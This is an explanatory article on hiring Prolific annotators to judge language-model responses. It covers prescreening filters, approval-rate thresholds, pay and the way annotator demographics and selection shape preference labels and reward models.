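# Recruiting annotators on Prolific to judge language model outputs: screening, approval thresholds and the effect of demographics on preference labels

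## How people are hired on Prolific to compare model responses

A preference label records which of two or more language model responses a person judged best. Developers train chatbots on such labels because many qualities they want, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone, cannot be checked against a correct answer. Annotators, who are paid to judge the responses, often come from Prolific, a London company founded in 2014 that recruits people for academic and commercial research.

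Researchers usually restrict a study with prescreening filters, which determine in advance which annotators can see it. Typical filters require fluent English, a degree, a minimum number of past submissions (a submission is one annotator's completed entry in one study) or an approval rate of 95% or 99%. The approval rate is the share of an annotator's past submissions that researchers approved rather than rejected. For a rating task of its own, in which people compared pairs of answers, Prolific recruited one group of annotators with a 100% approval rate and at least 250 completed studies. Because these filters determine who judges the responses, they may affect how a model trained on those judgements behaves.

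### From a prompt to a preference label

Bhatia (2026), in *Post-training an LLM with human data*, describes a small project that Viviana Márquez built at Prolific to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available language model, to answer like a helpful pirate. Ten annotators first rewrote 100 draft answers in pirate style. Training on the rewrites gave the model the voice, but its answers stayed thin, so Márquez turned to preference labels to make them more useful.

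The model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. An annotator read a prompt and its two responses, then picked the more helpful one, which the instructions defined as more detailed, more practical and more directly useful. Bhatia did not ask which response annotators preferred, reasoning that such an open question leaves people to use their own criteria and creates artificial disagreement. This is sensible if the aim is helpfulness, but it means that a "preference" label can record how someone applied a researcher's criterion, and that person may have liked the other response better.

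Five annotators judged each pair, for a total of 5,000 choices. The 250 annotators each judged 20 pairs on average in about 11 minutes, or about 33 seconds to read a prompt and two responses and choose between them. The full set took 2 hours and 22 minutes to collect.

The project kept only the pairs on which annotators voted 5–0 or 4–1 for training and dropped the 3–2 splits. Bhatia acknowledges the trade-off, since close pairs may carry information about hard cases. If 70% of all eligible annotators would pick response A over response B, five drawn at random will favour A by at least 4–1 about 53% of the time and B by at least 4–1 about 3% of the time. The pair will be dropped the other 44% of the time. If the pair is kept, the training data contain the prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one, and any minority vote is recorded only in the log of raw votes.

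Other projects collect more detailed judgements. An annotator may rate a single response from 1 to 5, or place a pair on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with or without a tie in the middle. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback that almost everyone still reduces these judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

### From labels to a score

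A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to score responses. Developers use its scores to train a language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

To get from choices to scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B, then

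P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If 70% of labels favour A, the gap in scores that fits is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. If 90% do, the gap is about 2.2. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 0.85 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 5.85 and 5.

The developer finds these gaps by repeatedly adjusting the reward model to reduce a total penalty. Each label adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose one pair has ten labels, seven for A and three for B. If the model scores the two responses equally, the total penalty is 6.9. If it scores A higher by 2, the total rises to 7.3, because the three labels for B add large penalties. The total is lowest, at 6.1, when the model scores A higher by 0.85.

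A reward model computes its scores from the text, so what it learns from one pair of responses affects how it scores others. If annotators tend to choose the longer response, length will raise the scores of responses that no annotator saw. According to Lambert, the score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface. Lambert also doubts that a single number can represent people's preferences, which drift while they label, depend on how a question frames the choice, and are sometimes circular. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

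The pirate project used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, to widen the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses. DPO makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption. By the end of training, the model separated chosen from rejected responses with 100% accuracy, which Bhatia treats as partly a warning sign of memorisation. The model's responses to prompts outside the training set were better evidence, as they kept the pirate voice and now gave structured advice with steps a person could follow.

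### Who is in the pool

Prolific runs a closed pool, and applicants must join a waitlist. According to Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?*, the company invites people based on the demographics and expertise that researchers currently want, rather than in order of sign-up, so some people wait hours and others months. Demand from researchers has therefore shaped the pool before any filter applies. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* reports that the company invites 13% of applicants and that 55% of those invited get through onboarding, which is about 7% of all applicants.

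New annotators take a live video selfie, which an outside verification service matches to a government photo ID. Prolific's *Verification and Onboarding Guide* also requires a mobile number from the country of residence and a PayPal account in the same name, and forbids VPNs, which would disguise a person's location. The company compares date of birth, country and gender with the documents and permanently bans anyone whose details don't match. It later makes surprise checks that require a new selfie. ID documents don't show first language or politics, and for most traits Prolific relies on annotators' own answers to questionnaires. It advises researchers to ask again at the start of a study.

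Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, report 101,954 active Prolific participants in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. Prolific counts people as active if they took part in a study within the previous three months. Bhatia puts the worldwide figure at more than 300,000 over 90 days. The two sources do not fully agree, since Bhatia also reports roughly 165,000 active people in the US and UK with English as their first language, more than the roughly 155,000 that Sehgal and colleagues report for everyone in those two countries. Either number is best read as an estimate for its date.

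Outside these three countries, Prolific recruits largely in other members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. Prolific's *Verifying your identity FAQ* also lists some non-OECD countries as supported, including Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Prolific has a smaller group of participants within its pool for AI work. According to its *Participants skilled at AI tasks*, they have verified experience or have passed a test in a skill such as fact-checking.

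Many annotators are very experienced. The 408 whose records Sehgal and colleagues examined had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of almost 1,750 each. The researchers had recruited only people who had completed more than ten studies, so the average for the whole pool is probably lower.

### Pay and cost

Researchers must pay at least £6 or $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends at least £9 or $12. Prolific also charges a platform fee of 42.857% of the reward for companies and a third for universities and non-profits, according to *What is your pricing?*. At the recommended rate, an 11-minute task like the pirate comparison would pay $2.20, or $550 for 250 annotators. The fee would bring the total to $786 for a company or $733 for a university or non-profit, before any tax, which is around 15 cents per label.

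According to Prolific, annotators receive a fixed reward per submission, however long they take, so the hourly rate is only a yardstick. To check whether a study meets the minimum rate, the company uses the median time annotators took, as it explains in *Underpaying studies*. An annotator who finishes the $2.20 task in five and a half minutes earns $24 an hour instead of $12. Faster annotators therefore earn more per hour, although Prolific flags exceptionally fast submissions.

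### The life of a submission

A submission starts when an annotator reserves a place in a study. It becomes active when the annotator begins work, and moves to "awaiting review" when they enter a completion code at the end. The researcher then reviews the work and decides whether to approve it. The possible outcomes, as defined by Prolific, differ in who causes them and who bears the cost.

| Ending | Who brings it about | Payment | The place in the study |
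|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | The researcher | Yes | Stays filled |
| Approved automatically | Prolific's system, on day 21 | Yes | Stays filled |
| Rejected | The researcher or Prolific | No | Reopens |
| Returned | The annotator, sometimes at the researcher's request | None unless the researcher chooses to pay | Reopens |
| Timed out | Prolific's system, after a maximum time | None unless the researcher approves by hand | Reopens |

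Researchers can reverse a rejection but not an approval. An annotator whose work is rejected loses the fee for that task, and Prolific also penalises annotators for rejections and removes those who collect too many. Prolific therefore asks researchers to keep rejections to a minimum and, in many cases, such as when an annotator hasn't finished the study, to ask the annotator to return the submission instead. The annotator then avoids a rejection, and the researcher can offer the place to someone else.

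An approval on Prolific is not always a sign of quality, because some work is approved without review. Under Prolific's *Submission approval rules and timeframes*, submissions that nobody has reviewed by day 21 are approved automatically, and the annotator is paid. They get the same status as submissions that a researcher checked line by line. Prolific usually can't judge the answers itself, because it never sees them when a study runs in an outside survey tool. The annotator's record then depends heavily on what researchers chose to approve or reject.

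Researchers rejected 0.5% of submissions across all Prolific studies in 2025. Prolific attributes this low rate to the checks that keep bad annotators out. Those checks may well contribute, but the rate would be low even with a mediocre pool, because Prolific discourages rejection, offers returns as an alternative and approves submissions by default.

### Mechanical Turk, where the filters began

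Screening workers by past approval developed on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), before Prolific had an AI business. Amazon opened the marketplace in 2005, and people there did small tasks for a few cents each, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Workers registered themselves, with looser identity checks than Prolific's, and Amazon set no minimum pay. In the In These Times essay *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, longtime MTurk worker Krista Pawloski describes clients, known as requesters, who refused to pay for finished work and faced no repercussions.

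In an open market where the quality of work varied, a worker's approval record was one of the few things requesters could use to select workers. Researchers who moved to Prolific kept using approval thresholds, although workers there had already passed an entry check and had their work rejected far less often.

The move from MTurk to Prolific was well under way before MTurk closed. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* attributes MTurk's decline among researchers to better quality controls at Prolific and its competitor CloudResearch. Prolific often cites a 2023 comparison by Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, in which one high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on MTurk. Amazon closed MTurk permanently on 30 September 2026. Requesters had another 30 days to review the last tasks, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's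 *FAQs* (2026) stated that any they left undecided would be approved automatically. Much of the older evidence on annotators and filters therefore concerns MTurk's workforce, which researchers can no longer hire.

### What a 70% share can hide

In the earlier example, 70% of labels favour response A, which gives a score gap of 0.85. Every annotator may have read both responses, with 70% thinking A was better. Or a third of the labels could come from people who click at random, while careful annotators pick A 80% of the time. The total would still be 70%, but the gap among the careful annotators alone would be 1.39. Some annotators may also have asked a chatbot and copied its verdict, so that part of the 70% would reflect the chatbot's answers instead of their own judgment.

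A's 70% share could also come from annotators who all worked carefully and alone, if the pool contains two equally large groups, one favouring A by 90% to 10% and the other evenly split. If the first group makes up only a quarter of the annotators recruited, A's share falls to 60% and the gap to 0.41, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same score gap for each of these 70% results. To know what a reward model has learned, a researcher also has to find out whether the annotators took care, whether they made the judgements themselves, and whose preferences the labels reflect.

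## Language, education and other filters: what they select

Researchers can restrict who sees a study before any labeling begins. They use language and education filters mostly to find annotators who can do the job. There is less evidence that these filters improve labels than their popularity suggests, and they can have a large effect on who takes part.

### How the filters work

Prolific offers several hundred prescreening filters, from first language to handedness. Most rely on self-reported information. The main exceptions are age and current country of residence, which Prolific keeps up to date, and a few filters that use platform records, such as approval rate.

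Age and country are also the only questions that every annotator has to answer. An education filter excludes anyone who skipped the education question, whatever degrees they hold. If 600 of 1,000 annotators are graduates and 50 of those graduates left the question blank, a degree filter will find 550. That is a small loss for a common trait, but each additional filter also excludes whoever skipped its question, and people who fill in long optional questionnaires probably differ from people who don't.

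Ticking several options within one filter widens the search. If a researcher ticks English and Polish under fluent languages, Prolific looks for annotators fluent in either, so a study that needs bilingual people can fill up with people fluent in only one. Adding separate filters narrows the search, because by default annotators must match all of them. If 550 of 1,000 annotators list a degree, 900 list fluent English and the two traits are unrelated, 495 people match both. Researchers can switch up to five filters from AND to OR, which here would admit 955 people, including 405 English speakers with no degree on record.

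Most Prolific annotators are comfortable in English, but the platform does not guarantee fluency, so researchers who depend on it have to add a language filter. Someone who copes well with a short survey may still miss a subtle error in the longer of two chatbot responses.

Prolific has two language filters. One selects people by their first language, and the other by the languages they speak fluently now. A Dutch lawyer who works in English every day passes a filter for fluent English but fails one for English as a first language. In bilingual places, people may not have one clear first language. *Lexical Complexity Prediction and Lexical Simplification for Catalan and Spanish* (2024), a project on how hard words are to understand, recruited some of its Catalan annotators through Prolific. Limiting them to native speakers was difficult because many people in Catalonia grow up with both Catalan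 and Spanish.

First language is closer to an identity than to a skill like fluency. Researchers can test how well an annotator reads English, but for most identities, such as religion, they usually have to rely on what the annotator reports. Researchers often filter by identity as a proxy for a skill, which selects people with that identity whether or not they have the skill.

### PrivacyAlign and two other recipes

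*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that send emails and messages for their users and sometimes reveal too much. Annotators read a scenario and two versions of the agent's message. They marked whether each version leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, then chose the better one and explained why.

The researchers admitted people who were at least 21, had completed an undergraduate degree, spoke fluent English, and had at least 200 past submissions and a 99% approval rate. Each annotator could make one submission of six items and was paid £10 an hour. The final dataset contains 3,516 annotations by 599 people living in more than 20 countries.

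Of the personal traits on this list, Prolific verifies only age; annotators reported their degree and fluency themselves. The limit of one submission per annotator probably did more than any filter on personal traits to spread the labels across people, since nobody could supply more than six of the 3,516 labels (0.17%). But it also means that every annotator has to read the guidelines and work through a practice example to label just six items, and can't apply what they learn to a second batch.

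Everyone in the dataset had to say they had a degree, so the data can't show whether graduates judge privacy better than other people or whether they judge it differently. The second question matters more here because Tamber and colleagues hold that human judgment helps define what a privacy violation is.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, asked annotators to compare a short text with a language model's rewrite of it and decide which used more persuasive language, and by how much. They required a BA in the arts or humanities, reasoning that such graduates have training in analysing texts. Annotators also had to be native English speakers in the UK or US with more than 300 submissions and an approval rate above 95%.

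Eighteen people annotated the whole dataset of 2,697 pairs. The researchers split the pairs into batches of 90 and had three annotators complete each one, which made about 90 completed batches. One person did 24 of them, more than a quarter of the labels. White annotators completed 97.8% of the batches. The filters were only partly responsible, because Pauli and colleagues also kept a list of high performers and eventually sent all remaining batches to people on it. This is a sensible way to get consistent work, but each round of selection made the group smaller. The reasoning about humanities graduates is plausible, but the study couldn't test it because it included no graduates of other fields and no non-graduates.

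Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) screened annotators for teaching experience in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*. The annotators compared conversations in which a human or an AI tutor helped a pupil with a maths problem, without knowing that any of the tutors were AI. The researchers first hired 21 people with a computer, fluent English and some teaching experience. They then added seven men and seven people aged 50 or over to improve the balance of sex and age.

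The final 35 annotators included 14 men. Seven came from the men-only group, so the other 28 annotators included only seven men. The median age was still 34 after the extra recruitment. Twenty of the 35 described themselves as black and 11 as white, but the researchers had not set out to adjust this balance.

Both studies paid English speakers on Prolific to compare pairs of texts. White annotators did nearly all the work in one study and made up less than a third of the group in the other. Neither study filtered for ethnicity, and the difference would have been hard to predict from their screening requirements alone. The groups were small and the recruitment methods differed in several ways, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to a single filter.

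### Native speakers and learners

The best direct test of the native-speaker requirement is *Rethinking Annotation* (Yoo, Putri and colleagues, 2022). In it, 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian did four kinds of task with known answers, such as deciding whether a review was positive or finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. They could consult either a dictionary or a machine translation.

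Yoo and colleagues compared annotations by native speakers and language learners. Native speakers got 85% of items right and learners 75%. When the researchers took majority votes, the native speakers' majority was wrong on 19 of 120 items and the learners' on 21.5, which reduced the gap from about ten percentage points to about two. Intermediate learners did about as well as advanced ones, and the learners who failed on the complex questions were mainly beginners. The researchers conclude that an intermediate level is enough for typical datasets.

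Learners took 6.7 minutes to complete ten items, compared with 4.1 minutes for native speakers. At those speeds, a fixed reward that works out to $12 an hour for a native speaker would pay a learner about $7.30 an hour.

These results concern tasks with right answers, where other annotators can outvote one person's mistake. Voting won't help if language learners all miss the same thing, such as a sarcastic tone. Some studies also need native command of the language. *MENLO* (2025) collected judgements of how native-like model responses are in 47 languages. Its outside annotators had to pass a fluency certification, and its expert annotators went through a 30-minute language interview, so the project did not rely on self-reported fluency.

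For most other comparisons, a filter for English as a first language excludes many capable people. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of whether one statement follows from another text or an image, removed only one of its 22 annotators for poor performance. A first-language filter would have excluded nearly all of the other 21, who included seven native speakers of Italian and five of German. Most of the group had learned English early, at an average age of just under eight.

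How researchers recruit people may matter more than either language filter. In the Catalan and Spanish project, students who used Spanish daily labelled in Spanish much more reliably than crowd workers did in Catalan, although some of the students had learned Spanish as a second language. The project had to drop 11 of the Catalan crowd workers. The comparison is loose because the languages differed, but the students were doing the task for a writing course, which suggests that motivation can outweigh native command.

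### What a degree adds

Many people in the Prolific pool already have a degree, so a degree filter changes the pool less than one might expect. *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women* used a British Prolific sample matched to the population by age and gender. In that sample, 289 of 498 people had at least a bachelor's degree, so the filter would have removed the other 42%.

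*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) provides the most useful evidence on how differently people excluded by an education filter would have labeled items. Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 Americans on Prolific, matched to the US population by sex, age and race. They compared graduates with people whose education ended at high school, holding the items and the annotators' gender, race and age constant.

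| Task | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a text (score from 0 to 1) | +0.03, not significant | +0.06 |
| Rating how offensive a comment is (1 to 5) | −0.02, not significant | +0.05, not significant |
| Rating how polite an email is (1 to 5) | −0.15 | −0.14 |

Annotators with a graduate degree did slightly better on the reading task, which has right answers, but the gain for those with a college degree was too small to distinguish from chance. Education had no clear effect on ratings of offence. Both groups of graduates rated emails as less polite than non-graduates did. In the same study, emails that other annotators had rewritten to be more polite averaged 3.6, against 2.8 for the originals, so the difference between graduates and non-graduates was close to a fifth of the difference between rewritten and original emails.

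There is little reason to call the harsher ratings better. Pei and Jurgens point out that education goes together with social status, and suggest that people of different status see the same message differently. A degree filter in a politeness study therefore selects the opinions of higher-status people, and a chatbot trained on those labels to be polite will learn their standard.

*VisJudge-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern when 603 people, mostly Americans recruited through CloudResearch, rated charts and other visualisations. Those with higher education and a relevant profession gave ratings somewhat closer to the experts', but the differences were limited, and the combined ratings of the others were still reliable.

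Requiring a degree may improve accuracy slightly, but hiring more annotators can achieve the same gain without excluding anyone. Suppose annotators without a degree spot the response with a factual error 75% of the time and graduates 78%. If five people judge each pair and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time when none has a degree and 92.6% when all do. Seven annotators without degrees would reach 92.9%, about the same accuracy as five graduates, but the two extra annotators would add 40% to the cost. When the task is to judge which of two sound responses people like, the filter has no such accuracy gain to justify excluding people.

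A degree filter probably also shifts annotators' politics, because graduates in the US and Britain have recently voted to the left of non-graduates. None of these studies measured how that shift affects labels. Requiring English as a first language, or residence in the UK or US, more obviously changes the mix of nationalities. It excludes most people who use chatbots in English as a second language, whose preferences may be just as relevant to the developer.

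Researchers could settle more of this if papers described their annotators more fully. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but their language proficiency for only 24.0% and any training for only 18.7%. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less than those that built datasets. The survey searched for papers that mention annotation prominently, so rates across the field may be lower.

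### Whether the answers are true

A filter is only as accurate as the answers it relies on. Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022) found this in *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* when recruiting people who could program in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. They filtered on Prolific for programming skills, fluent English and willingness to join a video call, then asked annotators to confirm their answers and take a short test.

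Of 680 people who completed the survey, 33% gave answers that did not match their Prolific profiles. Removing them and a few careless respondents left 428 people. Of these, 206 claimed to program in Node.js, but only 55 (27%) answered every test question correctly. Most of the questions came from *Do you really code?* (Danilova, 2021), which reports a lower failure rate in an earlier test on Clickworker, where 42% of members who claimed programming skill did not meet the criteria.

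Many of the 33% may have been correcting an old or careless profile rather than lying. A determined liar would have repeated the claim, especially as the study description listed the skills required. The 206 who claimed Node.js experience are more worrying because most of them failed. But passing required a perfect score, so some of those who failed may have been rusty or inexperienced programmers.

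The damage from false answers depends on how rare the trait is. *Lie for a Dime* (2017) describes four studies on Mechanical Turk in which a substantial number of people misstated their traits to get in. Its subtitle gives the paradox: most answers to screening questions can be honest while most people who end up in the study are impostors. If a share p of the pool has a trait and a share f of everyone else falsely claims it, then

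share of impostors = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

Suppose 3% of people without a trait claim to have it. If half the pool has the trait, as with a degree, about 3% of the people who pass the filter will be impostors. If 2% of the pool has it, about 60% will be. A researcher can therefore usually accept self-reports of common traits, such as a degree or fluent English, but not of rare ones, such as being a neurosurgeon.

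Prolific's filters performed much better in *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), an experiment on hate-speech labels that used them to recruit people with and without personal experience of such things as migration or belonging to a religious minority. When the researchers asked participants about this experience again, 97 of 104 answers matched the filter. All 52 people recruited for having the experience confirmed it. The seven mismatches were people recruited for lacking the experience who said they had it. Munir and colleagues attribute these mismatches to filters that were narrower than the researchers' own question. For example, someone outside the religious minorities on a list can still have direct experience of religious conflict.

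The 93% match is reassuring, but it measures only consistency, because it compares two statements by the same person. Nobody checked whether the 52 had actually had the experiences. The contrast with the programmers makes sense, since Prolific doesn't show annotators which filters a study uses, and people have little reason to claim a false religion if they don't know that a study filters by religion. They also can't switch an answer on the spot, because after deleting one they can't enter a new one until any studies they are active in have finished.

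Prolific's *How to improve your data quality from online research* advises researchers not to reveal in a study's title or description which traits they want. Reid and colleagues recommend stating the requirements, because people who can't see the filters need to know them. Either approach can be right, depending on whether the trait can be tested. Announcing a skill that the researcher will test anyway does little harm and spares people a wasted attempt, but announcing an identity that no one can test shows people what to claim. When an annotator's answers in a study conflict with their profile, Prolific suggests asking which is correct, since the two questions may have been worded differently, and asking them to return the submission if it was a misunderstanding.

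### Filters based on tests and experience

Some members of Prolific's group for AI work passed a test to join. *How Prolific is building an AI research community* (Laeber, 2025) describes a two-stage test that starts with a general exam in verbal comprehension, pattern recognition and problem solving. In the second stage, which imitates AI work, candidates compare model outputs against set criteria, find factual errors, support their corrections with sources, and write clear instructions. Those who do well on every part become "AI taskers". Prolific also offers separate groups for fact-checking, structured writing and comparative reasoning. For image, video and audio work, it selects people by their experience of similar tasks on the platform, which shows familiarity but not necessarily quality.

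By December 2025, these groups had more than 11,000 members (Sinha, 2025, *Prolific in 2025*), and researchers could also filter by test score. For specialist subjects, Prolific offers *Domain Experts*, such as doctors and programmers. The company tests them and checks their credentials and work history. It recommends higher pay for both groups.

A test is better evidence of skill than a self-reported answer, but it doesn't remove the older filters. According to Prolific's *AI taskers*, the company invites people to the assessment based on high approval rates and strong past performance, so people with poor records can't take it. If AI taskers turn out to give better labels, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the test. Laeber explains how the company built the assessment but gives no figures on the labels of those who pass.

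The comparative reasoning test is the closest to preference labelling, but whoever marks it has to decide which output is better. That is reasonable when one answer contains an arithmetic mistake. When the answers differ mainly in warmth or length, annotators pass by sharing the examiner's taste, so the test removes some of the disagreement that a preference study sets out to measure. Skill tests can also change a sample's make-up without this bias in the marking. Of the 55 programmers who passed the Node.js test, 85% were men.

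Researchers can also write their own test from the material they want labelled. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, recruited eight proficient German speakers on Prolific to decide whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. They kept six after a 50-item qualification round. An expert later labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the annotators' answers and agreed with their majority label on 88.3%. The project spent £18 of its £234 in annotator pay on the qualification round, and later used the 50 items as evaluation data.

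## Approval rate and number of past submissions: what the thresholds achieve

An approval rate records whether other researchers accepted someone's work in other studies. It is a much less direct check than a qualification round, which tests people on the material they will label, but it is free to use. How much a threshold of 95% or 99% improves the labels depends on why researchers reject work.

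### How an approval rate comes about

CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings*, a guide to the competing platform Connect, gives the example of someone with 5 rejections in 500 projects, whose approval rate is 99%.

Returned submissions are neither approved nor rejected, so they leave the rate unchanged. Suppose an annotator has 197 approvals, 3 rejections and 10 returns. The rate is 197/200, or 98.5%, so a 99% filter excludes this person. If the researchers had asked for returns instead of rejecting those 3 submissions, the rate would be 197/197, or 100%, for the same work. According to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, many annotators would agree to a return to avoid a rejection.

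Researchers can't reject whatever they dislike. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* lists valid and invalid grounds.

| What happened | May the researcher reject? |
|---|---|
| The annotator skipped a crucial question | Yes, if the survey made it compulsory and it wasn't demographic |
| The annotator failed attention checks | Yes, after one failure in a study under five minutes, or several in a longer one |
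| The annotator plainly made little effort, such as typing gibberish | Yes |
| The annotator finished exceptionally fast | Yes, if the time was three standard deviations below the mean |
| An authenticity check flagged the answers | Yes, if they are clearly not authentic |
| The annotator scored below an accuracy threshold | No |
| The annotator took too long | No |
| The annotator's answer to a repeated prescreening question didn't match | No, the researcher should ask for a return |
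| A technical error occurred that wasn't the annotator's fault | No |
| The annotator entered a wrong completion code, or none | No |

For preference labels, the rule on accuracy matters most. Suppose a study includes eight pairs in which one response contains a plain factual error, and an annotator prefers the faulty one in six of them. The researcher can drop that person's labels but still has to pay, and the annotator's approval rate doesn't fall. An attention check (a question that tells people which answer to give) catches someone who isn't reading but not someone who reads carefully and judges badly, so the approval rate measures diligence at best.

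The rule on speed sets the cutoff at three standard deviations below the mean completion time, which can be too low to catch anyone. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, report that one of their surveys took 9.8 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The cutoff for that survey would be minus 5.8 minutes, so nobody could have been too fast. Completion times often vary this much because a few people leave the survey open while they do something else.

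### Why nearly everyone has a high rate

Prolific's rules help explain why researchers on the platform rejected only 0.5% of submissions in 2025. When someone fails a fair comprehension check twice, Prolific tells researchers to request a return instead of rejecting the submission, so an annotator who repeatedly misunderstands instructions can keep a clean record. When someone made an effort but the data are poor, Prolific suggests approving the submission and excluding it from the analysis. Rejecting also takes more work than approving, because researchers have to reject submissions one at a time, according to Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?*, and Prolific may overturn a rejection that breaks its rules.

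Prolific removes annotators who collect too many rejections, so many of the people an approval threshold would exclude have already been removed by the time a researcher sets one.

MTurk's history gives another reason to doubt that Prolific's entry checks explain its low rejection rate. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) cites the same 0.5% rate for 40 million tasks that researchers ran through CloudResearch's software on MTurk, which had no comparable entry checks. Forty-nine percent of the researchers had never rejected a submission and another 38% had rejected less than 1%, although studies typically find careless responding in 8% to 12% of responses.

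Researchers have reasons to be lenient. Many ethics boards forbid them to withhold payment, checking work takes time, and a mistaken rejection harms someone who acted in good faith. Approving doubtful work saves each researcher effort, but it makes participants' approval records less useful to the next researcher who relies on them.

### What 95% and 99% let through

A 99% threshold allows two rejections in 200 submissions. If rejections are independent, an annotator whose submissions each have a 0.5% chance of being rejected, the platform average, has about an 8% chance of getting three or more rejections and failing the filter. An annotator whose submissions each have a 2% chance of being rejected has about a 24% chance of passing.

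| Past submissions | Rejections allowed at 99% | Chance that an annotator with a 0.5% risk fails | Chance that an annotator with a 2% risk passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9% | 40% |
| 200 | 2 | 8% | 24% |
| 500 | 5 | 4% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 20 | under 0.2% | under 0.1% |

An approval-rate threshold separates more reliable annotators from less reliable ones well only when they have many past submissions. At 200 submissions, the minimum used for PrivacyAlign, chance still has a large effect on who passes.

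A 95% approval threshold excludes almost nobody. It allows ten rejections in 200 submissions, and an annotator with a 2% chance of rejection on each submission has only about a 1 in 400 chance of exceeding that. Even an annotator with a 5% chance of rejection, ten times the average, would pass 58% of the time.

Real rejections are probably not independent. If a researcher splits a project into ten small studies, an annotator who misunderstands the instructions once could get several rejections. Annotators' habits also change, so a long record may mostly reflect how someone worked two years ago. Both problems make the approval rate less informative than it appears in the table.

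The effect of an approval-rate filter depends mostly on how much more often researchers reject careless work than careful work. Suppose 10% of annotators are careless, and researchers reject 2% of their submissions and 0.5% of everyone else's. Among annotators with 200 past submissions, requiring an approval rate of at least 99% would cut the careless share from 10% to 2.8%. If researchers rejected only 1% of careless annotators' submissions, the share would fall only to 7.6%.

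The effect on the labels is smaller still. If careful annotators prefer response A 80% of the time and careless ones click at random, A gets 77% of the labels without the filter. With the filter, A gets 79.2% in the first case and 77.7% in the second. A researcher who pools many labels per pair would hardly notice the difference, but each careless annotator matters more to one who relies on a single label per pair.

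Approval thresholds heavily disadvantage newcomers. An annotator whose first rejection comes on the tenth submission drops to a 90% approval rate. They then need ten approvals in a row to get back to 95%, and 90 in a row to reach 99%. Until then, they can't join any study with a 99% filter. Any rejection before the hundredth submission puts a person below 99%. At the average risk of rejection, about 39% of annotators would have at least one by then.

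Rejecting a submission is a serious decision because it lowers the annotator's approval rate, which can exclude them from later studies. Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions on online platforms, found that Prolific has processes to address unfair rejections. An annotator who wins an appeal gets the lost approval back, but may have missed studies while waiting.

### The evidence from MTurk

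Researchers trust the 95% rule largely because of an MTurk experiment that Peer led in 2014. The experiment compared 458 workers with approval rates above 95% and 236 with lower rates. Among those who received attention checks, 2.6% of the high-rated workers failed at least one, compared with 33.9% of the low-rated workers. The high-rated workers' data were equally good with or without attention checks, so the researchers concluded that a good reputation was enough to ensure good data.

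In their second experiment, they got 537 responses from high-rated workers in under two days, but only 30 from workers rated below 90% in ten days. They recognised that lenient requesters might have inflated the ratings, but thought it more likely that MTurk had driven bad workers out.

A threshold can't change a sample much if few of the workers it excludes would have taken part anyway. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, tested this by opening the same study to two groups of about 250 American workers. One group required an approval rate of at least 95% and more than 100 completed tasks, while the other was open to anyone. In the open group, only four people had a rate below 95%, and almost all had completed more than 100 tasks. In the filtered group, 81% passed all four attention checks, compared with 79% in the open group.

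Matherly (2019) found in *A panel for lemons?* that approval ratings were inflated, which Peer's team had considered less likely. In five studies with 1,875 MTurk workers, a bias towards positive evaluations left workers' ratings nearly indistinguishable except at the very top. Matherly therefore advised researchers to require a 99% approval rating instead of 95%, but warned that the tasks may have been less sensitive to differences in quality because they were largely subjective. Preference labels have the same difficulty.

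A 95% approval threshold no longer ensured good data on MTurk by the time Hauser and colleagues tested it. They recruited about 300 people under the usual requirement of a 95% approval rate and 100 past tasks, 300 whom CloudResearch had vetted and approved, and 300 whom it had blocked. On six reading questions, the approved group averaged 5.3 correct answers, the usual sample 4.6 and the blocked group 3.6. In the usual sample, 72% passed every attention check, compared with 80% to 90% of such workers in earlier years.

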